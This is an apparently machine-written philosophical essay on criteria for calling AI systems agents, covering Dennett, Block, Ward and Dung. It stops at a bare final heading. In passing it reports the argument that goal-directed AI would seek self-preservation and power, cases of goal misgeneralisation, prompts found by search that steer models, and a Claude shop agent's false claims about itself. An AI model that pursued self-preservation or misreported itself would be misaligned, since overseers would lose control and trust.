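# When to Call an AI System an Agent: Useful Mental-State Description and Adaptation Across Environments

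## Two criteria for calling an AI system an agent

An agent is something that acts in pursuit of goals. People are agents, most of us would count a dog as one, and a falling rock is not. Researchers disagree about whether a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, is an agent, partly because they disagree about what a program would have to do, or have inside it, to qualify.

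Francis Rhys Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, a paper for the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, proposed two criteria:

- **Description criterion:** a system has agency to the extent that it is useful to describe it in terms of mental states such as beliefs and goals.
- **Adaptation criterion:** a system has agency to the extent that it adapts its behaviour robustly, across a range of general environments, to achieve coherent goals.

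Ward regards the two criteria as "essentially equivalent". The description criterion comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent. The adaptation criterion is closer to how computer scientists talk about agents, and to a causal definition of agents as systems that adapt to achieve their goals.

Both criteria are matters of degree. In the survey *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) compares a thermostat, a chess engine and a human being. The thermostat pursues a temperature, the engine plans many moves ahead towards checkmate, and the human chooses goals, revises them and may pursue them for decades. The thermostat scores low on adaptation. If it is connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater, the room gets colder and colder, because each drop in temperature triggers more cooling. The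 thermostat also scores low on mental-state description. Although we can say that it "believes" the room is cold, List (2025) points out in *Can AI systems have free will?* that a purely mechanical account is sufficient and by some standards simpler.

Because both criteria come in degrees, their equivalence, read strictly, means that a system that scores higher on one also scores higher on the other. This is a fairly strong claim. Ward argues mostly from adaptation to description. Robust adaptation suggests that a system has learned a rich causal model of the world (there are theorems to this effect), and such a model makes talk of beliefs and goals more plausible. The paper gives no separate argument for the opposite direction, and the chess engine is a problem for it. Opponents find it very useful to suppose that the engine wants to protect its king, yet the engine can do nothing outside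 chess. A defender could reply that the description is only slightly useful because it covers such a narrow range of behaviour. Whether that reply works depends on how usefulness is measured.

### Narrow competence and irrelevant prompts

Ward describes two ways a system can fall short. A system trained to play chess or Go may adapt very well to reach its goal, but only within the game. A language model can deal with almost any subject, but its behaviour may shift for seemingly arbitrary reasons, such as irrelevant features of the prompt (the text that a user or developer gives it).

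That remark about language models was based on a study of prompt formatting. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed the layout of prompts while keeping their meaning, and found that the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model, varied by up to 76 percentage points. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, later tested seven models with twelve prompt templates and traced much of the apparent sensitivity to rigid scoring, which marks a correct answer wrong if the wording is unexpected. On one multiple-choice benchmark, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. The standard deviation fell to 0.005 when another language model judged the answers by their meaning.

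Wording seems to matter more when a model has to make a choice with no right answer than it does in those tests. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, had 82 models vote between two options. Anyone who picks A survives, and anyone who picks B dies if B is the minority choice. The researchers worded these rules in two ways without changing the outcomes. Models picked B in 4.3% of trials when the text stressed the individual's survival, and in 68.8% when it stressed the group's. This difference is weaker evidence against coherent goals than it may appear, because humans also reverse their choices when the framing changes, and nobody concludes that humans are not agents. A voter who reads the group wording could also reasonably expect more of the other voters to pick B, which would make B safer.

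That excuse does not apply to text unrelated to the task. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find instructions about unrelated things, such as personas, rituals and tone of voice, that pushed models towards the first answer option or towards even numbers in arithmetic problems. These prompts usually worked better than directly instructing the model to give those answers. Because the search selected them from many candidates, the results show that irrelevant text can steer a model but give very little evidence of how often it does in ordinary use.

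### What Ward concluded about language models

Agency is the first of Ward's three conditions for personhood. The other two are theory of mind, which is the capacity to have beliefs about what others believe, and self-awareness. Ward finds the evidence inconclusive on whether any current system meets the conditions for personhood. He is slightly more positive about agency alone, because many of the associated properties seem to emerge in large models after fine-tuning. However, many researchers doubt that mental states could apply to such systems even in principle.

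That judgement was about models of GPT-4's generation, and systems have since become far better at long tasks. Levine reports that by May 2026, AI systems could complete software tasks that take a skilled human about sixteen hours, with a success rate of about half. To finish tasks this long, a system has to keep its behaviour directed at a goal, so the result is some evidence that these systems meet the adaptation criterion. But the result comes from one family of tasks, and the tester supplied the goal.

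Neither criterion involves consciousness, which Ward discusses separately, when asking how people should treat AI systems. List distinguishes agency from consciousness because consciousness is a matter of subjective experience, while an outside observer can establish agency from how a system works and behaves. On this view, a system could in principle act on beliefs and goals without feeling anything. Some philosophers hold instead that agency requires consciousness. If they are right, a system could meet both criteria and still not be an agent.

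### Beliefs, policies and utility functions

List defines a belief as a representation of what things are like. A desire represents a state of things to bring about, or ranks several such states. An intention is the course of action that a system settles on based on both. In Levine's example, a pizza-delivery drone has a belief about where the customer lives (its map), a desire that the pizza end up there, and an intention to fly a certain route.

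In the mathematical description, the *environment* is the part of the world that the system observes and acts on. At each step $t$ the system receives an observation $x_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. The *history* $h_t = (x_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, x_t)$ records the observations and actions so far. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid h)$ is a rule for behaving that gives the probability of each possible next action after a given history. Every system that acts has a policy, even a thermostat.

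To get from behaviour to beliefs and goals, we need two more things. A *world model* is the system's account of how the environment works: which observations go with which states of the world, and how actions change those states. A *utility function* $u$ assigns a number to each complete course of events $\tau$, higher for the ones the system prefers. An ideal utility maximiser then uses the policy

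$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim Q_\pi}[u(\tau)],$$

where $Q_\pi$ is the probability that the world model assigns to each course of events if the system follows $\pi$. Roughly, the beliefs sit in the world model and in the system's current estimate of the state of the world, and the desires sit in $u$.

An observer sees only a system's behaviour, which is a problem for most experiments on language models. Suppose the drone sets a pizza down in the middle of a highway. It may have a harmless goal and a bad map, or an accurate map and the goal of causing a crash. As Levine notes, many pairs of goal and world model fit the same behaviour, and observation alone cannot identify the right pair without further assumptions. An experimenter who controls what the system believes can rule out some of these pairs.

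### How developers train language models and build agents from them

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. It takes in text and gives a probability for each token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. To produce an answer, software picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. In the vocabulary above, the model is a policy, the text so far is its history, and the next token is its action.

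The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages of training. In *pre-training*, developers show the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens that came next more probable. This lowers the average surprise, $\mathbb{E}[-\log s(x)]$, where $s(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to a text $x$. The result is a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives.

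*Post-training* turns the base model into something people can use. Developers first train it on chosen examples. They then apply *reinforcement learning*, which scores the model's outputs and makes high-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Developers also train many recent models to write out intermediate reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before answering.

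Ward warns that a system trained on a reward function may not adopt that function as its goal. In goal misgeneralisation, for instance, a system trained on a correct reward competently pursues the wrong goal once its environment changes. The training method can therefore suggest which goals to look for, such as predicting text in a pre-trained model or getting reward in one trained with reinforcement learning, but someone still has to check whether the model has them.

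People use "agent" for several different products, so it helps to distinguish them. GPT-5 is a *model*. ChatGPT is a *system* that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. A *language-model agent* is a model inside scaffolding, which is engineers' term for code that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop. If a user asks the agent to book a flight, the model writes a command, the scaffolding carries it out in a web browser and returns the resulting page to the model as new text, and the cycle repeats until the booking is done.

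Engineers' definitions mostly describe this last kind of product. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can plan towards goals, carry out tasks with many steps and uncertain outcomes, and act on its environment with little or no human oversight. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) gives a stricter definition that explicitly excludes basic chatbots and systems that keep no memory between inputs. Even when a product meets either definition, it may be unclear whether its behaviour is robust, or its goals coherent, in Ward's sense. The answer may also differ between a model and the agent built from it, because a goal stored in the scaffolding's memory can stay fixed over a long task during which the model alone would drift. This may be why *Artificial Persons* (2026), a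 philosophical study, takes language-model agents as its main candidates for personhood.

### Why the answer matters

The most practical reason is that someone who knows a system's stable goals can say something about what it will do in situations nobody has tested. If the system has no stable goals, predictions based on goals will fail in those situations, and an account of its mechanism or past behaviour is a safer guide.

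Safety is the reason researchers mention most. Ward observes that arguments for catastrophic risk from AI usually start from goal-directedness, on the grounds that an agent with almost any final goal has reason to preserve itself and gain power, because both help it achieve that goal. This argument mostly doesn't apply to a system that is barely an agent, and some researchers propose building AI without goals for that reason. Such a system could still do harm by mistake or in the wrong hands. If a system is an agent, both its goals and its beliefs need checking, as the drone with the bad map shows.

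Agency is at most part of what gives an AI moral standing. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes a controversy over whether either moral agency or sentience, without the other, is enough to make something a person. Moral agency requires more than the agency discussed here; on List's account, it also requires a capacity for moral thought, which most animals lack. Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, require an AI to meet all three of Ward's conditions and others, such as independent thought and inner continuity, to count as a subject with full moral status.

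The evidence comes from several kinds of work. Philosophers argue over whether useful description is enough to call a system an agent, and mathematicians prove what a system must contain if it adapts well enough. Experimenters offer models choices to test whether their preferences are consistent, or set them tasks and then change the environment. They also alter what a model believes and check whether its actions change accordingly. Investigators use logs to reconstruct the motives of deployed agents after something has gone wrong, with no control over what the agents believed at the time. Other researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to read beliefs and goals from a network's internal activity, which could in principle distinguish the drone with the bad map from the one with the bad goal.

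## Arguments that useful description is enough

Daniel Dennett, the American philosopher behind Ward's description criterion, argued for decades that having beliefs and goals means being predictable in terms of them. If Dennett was right, a language model is an agent whenever describing it in terms of beliefs and goals is useful enough, whatever is going on inside it.

### Three ways to predict a chess program

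Dennett's "Intentional Systems" (1971) and *The Intentional Stance* (1987) distinguish three strategies for predicting what something will do. In the *physical stance*, we predict from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. In the *design stance*, we predict from what its parts are for, assuming they work properly. In the *intentional stance*, we work out what the thing ought to believe if it is rational, given what it can observe, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. Then we predict that it will do whatever would best serve those wants if those beliefs were true.

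Dennett's main example in 1971 was a chess-playing computer. Suppose a person playing White against a program wants to predict its next move. The white queen has just captured the black queen, and a black rook can safely capture the white queen in return.

- **Physical stance:** Record the voltage at every transistor in the computer and calculate how the currents will flow over the next second. In principle this gives the exact move, and it would also cover the case where someone spills coffee on the machine. In practice nobody can do it.
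- **Design stance:** Read the code. A typical program looks several moves ahead, scores each position it could reach (nine points for a queen, five for a rook, one for a pawn), and picks the move that leads to the best score against good replies. Without the recapture, the program ends up about nine points behind. With it, the two sides are roughly level, so the program will recapture. This calculation goes wrong if the hardware is faulty.
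- **Intentional stance:** The program wants to win, and it knows that its rook can take the queen. So it will take the queen. A club player can work this out in a second without having seen the code. The prediction goes wrong if the program has a bug, or if it has found a better move that the player missed.

Predicting a system's behavior from its design takes much less work than predicting it from physics, and predicting it from goals takes less still, but each step adds an assumption that may be false. When a prediction fails, we can return to the design or the physics. A player who notices that a program always mishandles a certain endgame will stop explaining its moves by its goals and look for the bug.

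In 1971 Dennett claimed only that the intentional stance works on some machines, and left open whether they really had beliefs. He later made the stronger claim that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is by definition an agent (quoted in List).

Philosophers call this kind of view *interpretationism*. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, define it as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They judge an explanation by its accuracy, its power (whether it makes predictions in many circumstances that we can specify independently) and its tractability (how easily we can derive those predictions).

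Saying that a friend wants coffee is useful because it predicts that the friend will buy a cup, will stop wanting more after several cups, and may well want coffee again tomorrow. A complete account of the friend's cells would be more accurate, but nobody could use it to predict whether the friend will want coffee. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is also very easy, but it has no predictive power, because we can't tell when an apple wants to fall except by watching it fall.

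### Why usefulness is not a matter of taste

If a system is an agent because somebody finds it useful to call it one, agency seems to be in the eye of the beholder. Dennett answered this worry in "Real Patterns" (1991), using an idea from information theory. Some data contain a pattern if there is a way to describe them that is shorter than listing them item by item. The description may contain errors, as long as correcting them doesn't use up the saving:

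$$L(H) + L(D \mid H) < L(D).$$

Here $L(D)$ is the number of bits needed to list the data $D$ in full, $L(H)$ is the length of the description $H$, and $L(D \mid H)$ is the length of the corrections.

One of Dennett's examples is a picture of black and white stripes with some noise added. Suppose the picture has 1,000 dots, so listing them takes 1,000 bits. If ten dots are wrong, we can describe the stripes in a few bits and give the positions of the ten exceptions at about ten bits each, for a total of little more than 100 bits. If a random half of the dots are wrong, the corrections take as much space as the full list and no pattern is left. Whether the shorter description exists is a fact about the picture, even if no one has looked at it.

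Dennett then applied this to agents. In the Game of Life, a mathematical toy, simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. One can build a working computer out of these cells and have it play chess. An observer who recognises the chess program can predict roughly what comes next almost at once, with some risk of error, while calculating every cell gives a perfect prediction but is extremely slow.

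*The Intentional Stance* makes a similar point with imaginary Martians who can calculate the path of every particle on Earth. They could predict each movement of a stockbroker's fingers as the broker places an order for shares. But unless they also saw the broker as having beliefs and desires, they would miss a real regularity, which is that the same order could have gone through in countless other ways, such as by a phone call or different keystrokes.

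So we can test the claim that a chess engine wants to protect its king by checking whether it shortens the description of the engine's games. Dennett accepted, however, that two different sets of beliefs and desires might fit the same behaviour about equally well, with errors in different places, and held that no deeper fact would then settle which set was right. This is an uncomfortable answer for an engineer who has to decide whether Levine's pizza drone has a bad map or a bad goal, though in practice observing more of the drone's behaviour would usually settle the matter.

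### The thermostat

We can predict a thermostat's behavior by supposing that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes that the room is colder. Critics of Dennett object that if being predictable in this way is enough to have beliefs, far too many things have them.

The usual reply, as in List's remark about the simpler mechanical account, is that a description in terms of beliefs has to do better than the alternatives. "Heating on below 20 degrees" is just as easy to use and more accurate, because something that wanted a warm room might also do something about an open window. Dennett was more willing to attribute beliefs to thermostats. He saw no sharp line between a thermostat and a person, but held that as a device gains more ways to sense and affect the world, fewer interpretations fit its behavior and attributing beliefs to it explains more. The two replies are compatible if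 agency comes in degrees, as it does in Ward's criterion.

List applies the first reply to chess computers as well. We can describe such a machine as a fixed rule that takes each board position to the next one, without mentioning choices or goals, and List concludes that it is unnecessary to see the machine as making choices. This is less convincing than the same point about thermostats, because predicting a move from the rule requires computing it, which amounts to running a second chess program. A human opponent can't do that, but can predict a good deal by assuming that the machine is trying to win. List also concedes in a footnote that if the rule can only be stated by reference to the machine's objective function, we may not have removed the goals from the description.

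The test's result depends largely on whether the competing explanation must be usable or only has to exist. If it only has to exist, humans fail the test too, since our behaviour also has a physical explanation. It seems better to require a usable one. By that standard, the thermostat is not an agent in any interesting sense, and the chess program is a narrow agent.

### A machine that looks everything up

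Ned Block's objection in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) is harder to answer. Block imagined programmers writing down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour and storing them all in a computer. When a person types a sentence, the computer finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the person replies, the computer finds a conversation that begins with all three lines and prints the fourth, and so on. It would converse as well as a person for an hour. Block thought it obvious that this machine had no more intelligence than a jukebox, although an observer would find it extremely useful to treat the machine as having beliefs.

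Dennett replied that no such machine could exist. If there are only ten sensible choices for each word, a 100-word conversation can go in $10^{100}$ ways, while the observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. Anything that converses well and fits inside the universe must therefore work out its replies without storing every possible conversation. Block had anticipated this answer, and held that a theory of what intelligence is must be correct about possible machines as well as ones we could build.

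Lederman and Mahowald discuss a real case that looks similar, the 1966 chatbot ELIZA. It produced canned replies by simple rules, and people sometimes credited it with understanding. Lederman and Mahowald argue that treating ELIZA as a lookup table explains its behavior better than the hypothesis that it had beliefs, because the lookup table account predicts its mistakes. This argument works for ELIZA but not for Block's machine, which makes no mistakes until its hour is up. It seems an interpretationist must either accept that Block's machine has beliefs or say that the beliefs we detect belong to the programmers, who did all the thinking in advance.

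Block's machine is a weaker objection to counting language models as agents, because the arithmetic rules out a full lookup table. A model could still rely heavily on memory, and researchers can check for this by testing it on material missing from its training. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) describes one such check. Researchers trained a small model on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They picked one of the four possible opening moves and left out every game that began with it. The model did equally well in the games it had never seen, so it had learned something more general than a list of games, although other researchers think it may have been thousands of narrow rules.

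### Whom does the description have to be useful to?

People differ in how readily they see minds in things, and they are easily influenced. In *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 American adults with little knowledge of AI to four groups. Three groups each watched a different video, less than five minutes long. One explained that language models predict the next word, another gave tips for using them as tools, and the third presented them as companions that people can talk to like a close friend. The fourth group saw no video. Everyone then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how capable language models are of 40 things, such as reasoning, holding beliefs and getting hungry.

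The mean rating was 3.37 in the group that saw the companion video and 2.89 in the group that saw no video. The videos about machines and tools had no reliable effect (2.80 and 2.90). The companion video raised ratings even for the 35 capacities it didn't mention, from 2.66 to 3.05.

In Chen and colleagues' study, a short video changed people's ratings of language models while the models stayed the same. Interpretationists don't claim that a system is an agent whenever people are inclined to describe it as one, which would make its agency depend on how it was advertised. Lederman and Mahowald stress that people can be wrong about which explanations are good. An ancient thinker may have been satisfied that apples fall because they want to, and was mistaken. Chen and colleagues measured what people believe about language models, but did not test whether those beliefs helped anyone predict what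 a model would do. To challenge interpretationism directly, an experiment would have to show that the predictive value of describing a system in mental terms varies between observers.

If agency depends on which descriptions are useful, it depends to some extent on the observer, because how tractable a description is depends on who uses it. A being with unlimited computing power would find physics tractable. Agency could also change with progress in engineering. Suppose that researchers found a simple mechanical account of a language model tomorrow, as easy to use as talk of beliefs and more accurate. If having beliefs depends on that talk beating the alternatives, the model would stop having them that day without having changed. "Real Patterns" avoids this result, because the shorter description of the behaviour would still exist even if a better one turned up. But then the thermostat's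 wants also count as a pattern, if a very small one. It is hard to see how an interpretationist can deny that thermostats have wants and also make agency fully independent of what observers know.

### New names, games and code

Lederman and Mahowald think that interpretationists already have a reasonable case for attributing beliefs to language models. If we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history and ask what Lu is like, it may say that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. We can predict this by assuming that the model believes what we told it and has general beliefs about professors. We can't predict anything by hand from the correct explanation in terms of training data and weights. Even if the model makes up the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can treat that claim as a belief and predict that the model will put Lu's office in Cambridge. Lederman and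 Mahowald accept that the hypothesis that models have beliefs would fail if a model gave wildly inconsistent answers to every question.

Their main argument is about names. It is directed against the idea that a language model is like a library or a photocopier, which passes on meaning that people put into texts but has no beliefs or intentions of its own. They asked GPT-4 to pick a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and relate some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. It can't have inherited that reference from the training data if nobody had ever used it for Robespierre. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to something with it. So either the model had such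 an intention, or the reference comes from some human's intention at another point in the process. They consider four candidates:

- **People who rated the model's outputs in training.** Models without this training appear able to do the task too.
- **The model's makers.** One team might build a model to hold conversations while another builds an identical one to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the first model's names referred to anything.
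- **The user who wrote the prompt.** A random process could have produced the same prompt by chance, and the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
- **The reader.** They find this the most promising candidate, but it proves too much. If the wind happened to blow sand into the shape of a sentence, a reader could make sense of that as well.

They conclude that new names are some evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. The evidence is fairly weak, because a sceptic can deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone until a reader works out who fits the description. They say they have some sympathy with this kind of view. The Lu example is less ingenious but bears more directly on Ward's criterion, because it concerns what we can predict by attributing beliefs.

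Goldstein and Levinstein write that, for an interpretationist, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote them. One of their examples is the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. In experiments by Mei and colleagues, an earlier version of ChatGPT made more generous proposals if it had previously played the responder. GPT-4's proposals stayed the same, but it asked for less as a responder if it had previously been the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein take this as a sign that models can reason about other players. It could also mean that the models are sensitive to whatever text came before, and that sensitivity is what makes people doubt that their goals are coherent.

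Coding agents are better evidence. They break a request into subgoals, write code across several files, run tests and try something else when the tests fail. We can naturally describe such an agent as having beliefs about the code, a desire to meet the user's specification, and an intention to carry out its current plan, which it often writes out as a list and then follows. However, Goldstein and Levinstein raise three complications.

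The first objection is that the user sets the goals, so the agent's desires may only reflect its instructions. This seems the least serious objection, because an employer sets many of an employee's goals and we still predict the employee's behaviour from them. Attributing desires to the agent also lets us predict behaviour that isn't in its instructions, such as going back to a file it broke by accident.

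The lack of lasting memory matters somewhat more, because an agent that starts each session from nothing never builds up a stable set of beliefs. Still, beliefs that last for only one session can explain what the agent does in that session, and scaffolding can supply the missing memory.

The agent's dispositions may also be shallow. Pre-training, later fine-tuning, the developer's instructions and the user's request all influence its behaviour, with no clear order of priority. If the resulting dispositions are inconsistent, predictions from a single set of goals will fail whenever other dispositions guide its behaviour. Such failures would threaten the interpretationist case, which depends on accurate prediction.

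The patchwork worry resembles the more general worry about models' sensitivity to prompts. Goldstein and Levinstein call this sensitivity potentially the most serious threat and suggest two replies. The first is that each session may produce a separate agent, so the one playing chess today wants to win and has no interest in the poetry another wrote yesterday. The second is that the model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people because it doesn't always say what it believes.

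Both replies have a drawback. If every session is a new agent, learning about one tells us little about the next, and the attribution loses much of its predictive power. The goal of pleasing the user would be a good predictor if we could say in advance what pleases a given user. If we decide what the user wanted only after seeing the model's answer, attributing the goal adds nothing, as with the apple that wants to fall. They leave the matter open and propose testing how a model's strategy in games changes when the prompt does.

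### Usefulness as evidence of something real

One can take usefulness seriously without adopting Dennett's definition. List treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence that a system is an agent, just as the success of explanations in terms of gravity is evidence that gravity exists. On this view, that success is not what makes the system an agent, so a better mechanical account of a language model might change our evidence about whether it is an agent but would not change whether it is one.

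In *Going Whole Hog*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2025) also argue from evidence, but they reach the much stronger conclusion that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent on a par with humans. They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understands and answers a question about the capital of France. They argue that something that reliably answers questions on a topic knows about that topic, and that it believes whatever it knows. They also argue that answering is an action, that actions come with intentions, and that intentions come with goals.

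They answer Block with an analogy. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we have strong evidence that Jones is the killer, and the mere possibility of an innocent explanation doesn't weaken it. Similarly, Block's machine shows that good conversation could be misleading evidence of a mind, but not that it is misleading in ChatGPT's case.

Cappelen and Dever respond to sceptics who deny that ChatGPT "answers" questions in the sense that implies action. They argue that people are extremely good at telling what has a mind, and put the success rate at well over 99%. They add that a great many people judge that language models say and believe things. They don't see ELIZA as much of a problem for this argument, because it fooled people only briefly. In one transcript, a vice-president who didn't know that ELIZA was a program wrote "this is ridiculous" after four of its sentences.

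This seems to be the weakest part of their case. The success rate comes from people, dogs, trees and refrigerators, which are easy to classify. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that judgements about language models are much less firm. Cappelen and Dever could reply that the participants had little experience with the models (most had used ChatGPT a few times at most), and that considered judgements would be steadier. But *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026), a paper in *Frontiers in Psychology*, describes a further problem, which is that companies deliberately design chatbots to seem human. Our good record of detecting minds comes from things that were not designed to seem as if they had one, so it may not extend to chatbots.

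If usefulness is only evidence, we also need to say what it is evidence for. Part of List's answer is that beliefs and goals must make a difference to what the system does. The system would not have acted as it did without a given goal, and it would act the same way in other, similar circumstances if it still had that goal. Experiments that alter a model's beliefs can test this.

### Whether a mechanical account makes beliefs redundant

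Many sceptics think that none of this matters, because we already know that what language models do is predict the next token. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* quotes the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, who has called a language model "just a statistical algorithm". If the algorithm accounts for everything the model does, explaining its behaviour doesn't seem to require beliefs or goals.

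The standard reply is that explanations at different levels need not compete. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished what a system computes and why, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry the procedure out. For example, human skin detects whether the surroundings are too hot or too cold by comparing signals from warm-sensitive and cold-sensitive nerve cells, and those signals travel along particular nerves to the brain. The facts about nerves don't refute the claim that skin detects temperature. List makes the same point about people, whose neurons have a complete description of their own, and about software, which no engineer could work on by thinking only of electric currents. Cappelen and Dever add that the opposing arguments rely mostly on the word "just". A hundred-dollar bill is dyed cotton and linen, but it isn't just dyed cotton and linen, because it is also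 money.

The reply from levels is correct, but it can't show that a system has beliefs, since a thermostat can also be described at more than one level. Talk of a thermostat's beliefs is redundant because the lower-level account gives the same predictions for no more effort. "It predicts the next token" doesn't make talk of a language model's beliefs redundant in this way, because it is true of every language model and doesn't specify which token will come next. Someone who wants to know what a coding agent will do after a failed test learns almost nothing from it, but gets a fairly good answer by assuming that the agent is trying to make the tests pass. Lederman and Mahowald expect this to remain true as methods for studying the inside of networks improve, since those methods typically produce accounts as complicated as neuroscience, though a simple enough account could still prove them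 wrong.

A different redundancy argument is stronger but narrower. Language models often describe their own thoughts and feelings, and the obvious explanation is that they learned from human writing, which is full of such descriptions. As *Three frameworks for AI mentality* points out, we would expect these reports whether or not they were true. Some are plainly false. For example, a version of Claude running a vending machine business at Anthropic said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. So what models say about themselves is poor evidence for the description criterion. The argument is much weaker against evidence from what they do, such as repairing a program over many steps.

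The same paper accepts that mechanism matters for some mental concepts. About 4% of people report little or no mental imagery, yet they can do tasks that most people do by rotating an object in their mind. We say these people manage without imagery, rather than with an unusual kind of it, because the concept of imagery is partly about how the task is done. The paper calls such concepts "deep". It suggests that pain and nausea are deep, while belief and desire are "shallow", meaning that they apply to anything that works in roughly the right way at a high level. If belief is shallow, the description criterion can ignore most of what happens inside a network. Representationalists, who think a belief has to be an internal state of the right kind, would deny that the criterion can ignore this.

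## Accounts that demand more than useful description

Many philosophers think that a system could be easy to predict from its beliefs and goals, adapt well in pursuit of those goals, and still not be an agent. They disagree about what would be missing. To compare their views, suppose that one language model runs in two sessions at once. In one, it is instructed to negotiate for someone who wants to buy a used van as cheaply as possible, and in the other, for the van's owner, who wants the highest price. The two negotiators exchange emails, bluff, make concessions and settle on £8,000.

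We can predict most of these emails from what each negotiator seems to know and want, and each changes tactics when the other does something unexpected. Within this one task, both do fairly well on Ward's two criteria. But the same weights produced both sides of the correspondence, so anyone who concludes that there is an agent here also has to say what the agent is.

### Beliefs that cause behaviour

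Representationalists hold that a belief is an internal state that represents the world and that a system can use in reasoning and decisions, as Frankish (2024) explains in *What are large language models doing?* Some, following the philosopher Jerry Fodor, add that these states must have parts that recombine, roughly as words do. On this view, a system that can think that the buyer distrusts the owner must also be able to think that the owner distrusts the buyer.

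*Three frameworks for AI mentality* presents Fodor's argument for representationalism. We are good at predicting other people by their beliefs and desires, and Fodor argues that the best explanation is that people really contain such states and that these states cause their behavior. Representationalism also implies that Block's lookup machine has no beliefs, which is the conclusion most people want.

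Suppose both of our sessions contain the information that the van's clutch is worn. In the buyer's session this should lead to a demand for a discount, and in the owner's session to a change of subject. If the same kind of internal state produced both responses, depending on the aim it was combined with, a representationalist would have a good reason to call it a belief. We can't tell from the emails alone whether it does. Goldstein and Levinstein argue from research on the internal workings of networks that models satisfy key conditions of several theories of representation.

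Some theories of belief are stricter. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that beliefs get stronger when left alone, and that evidence against them puts the believer in an unpleasant state that motivates a response. Language models probably fail this test. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* replies that whether the test is appropriate depends on what we want to classify. Light-sensitive cells in vertebrate eyes respond to light with an electrical change in one direction, and those in insect eyes respond with a change in the opposite direction. A definition of vertebrate vision could mention the vertebrate kind of cell, but a definition of animal vision shouldn't. Similarly, a theory could be right about human belief and still be a bad test for machines.

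This reply doesn't address the basic demand for internal causes. Frankish answers that demand by pointing out that when we attribute beliefs to one another, we mostly want to understand and predict behaviour, and we assume nothing about the structure of brains. That seems right about ordinary usage. But internal structure matters to anyone who wants to know how far the predictions will hold, because a system like Block's machine is predictable only until its stored answers run out.

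### Agency as a profile

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung accepts Dennett's test, but only as the lowest level of one of five dimensions. The last column below gives Dung's scores for a chatbot without tools.

| Dimension | Lowest level | High level | Chatbot without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Attributing goals helps us predict it | It works out which actions lead to valuable outcomes | Lowest level |
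| Autonomy | It starts acting without a prompt | It also relies more on learning than on built-in knowledge | None |
| Efficacy | It affects a real or virtual environment under human supervision | It acts on the physical world without human help | None |
| Planning | It has learned that some outcomes are useful as steps to others | It makes coherent plans over long periods | Limited if it learns nothing from one chat to the next |
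| Intentionality | It has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons | No separate level | Left open |

Psychologists test for the difference between the two levels of goal-directedness in animals. They train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unappealing. If the rat presses less, it was acting on the value of the outcome, and if it keeps pressing, it was acting out of habit. We could try something similar with the buyer's negotiator by telling it halfway through that the buyer no longer cares about the price but needs the van tonight. If it kept haggling, it would look like the rat that acted out of habit.

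Dung argues for describing agency along five dimensions because this is more informative than a yes or no, or a single score. A bacterium moves without being prompted but can't plan, while a chatbot may be able to plan a little but acts only when prompted. On Dung's account, neither has more agency overall, because that would require scoring at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. This is hard to reconcile with Ward's criteria, which suggest a single scale. If agency is a profile, the two criteria may pick out different parts of it, so a system could meet one and not the other even if both are sound.

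The zeros in the table no longer apply to many products. A scheduler can start our negotiator every morning, and the negotiator can make offers and pay for the van if it has access to email and a bank account. These additions don't change the model, so one might object that autonomy and efficacy measure a system's opportunities more than its agency. Dung accepts a similar consequence for people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, and describes their agency as diminished. It seems more natural to say that their agency is intact but they have very few ways to use it. The objection doesn't apply to planning or to reflection on reasons, which are harder to add from outside.

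### Norms of one's own

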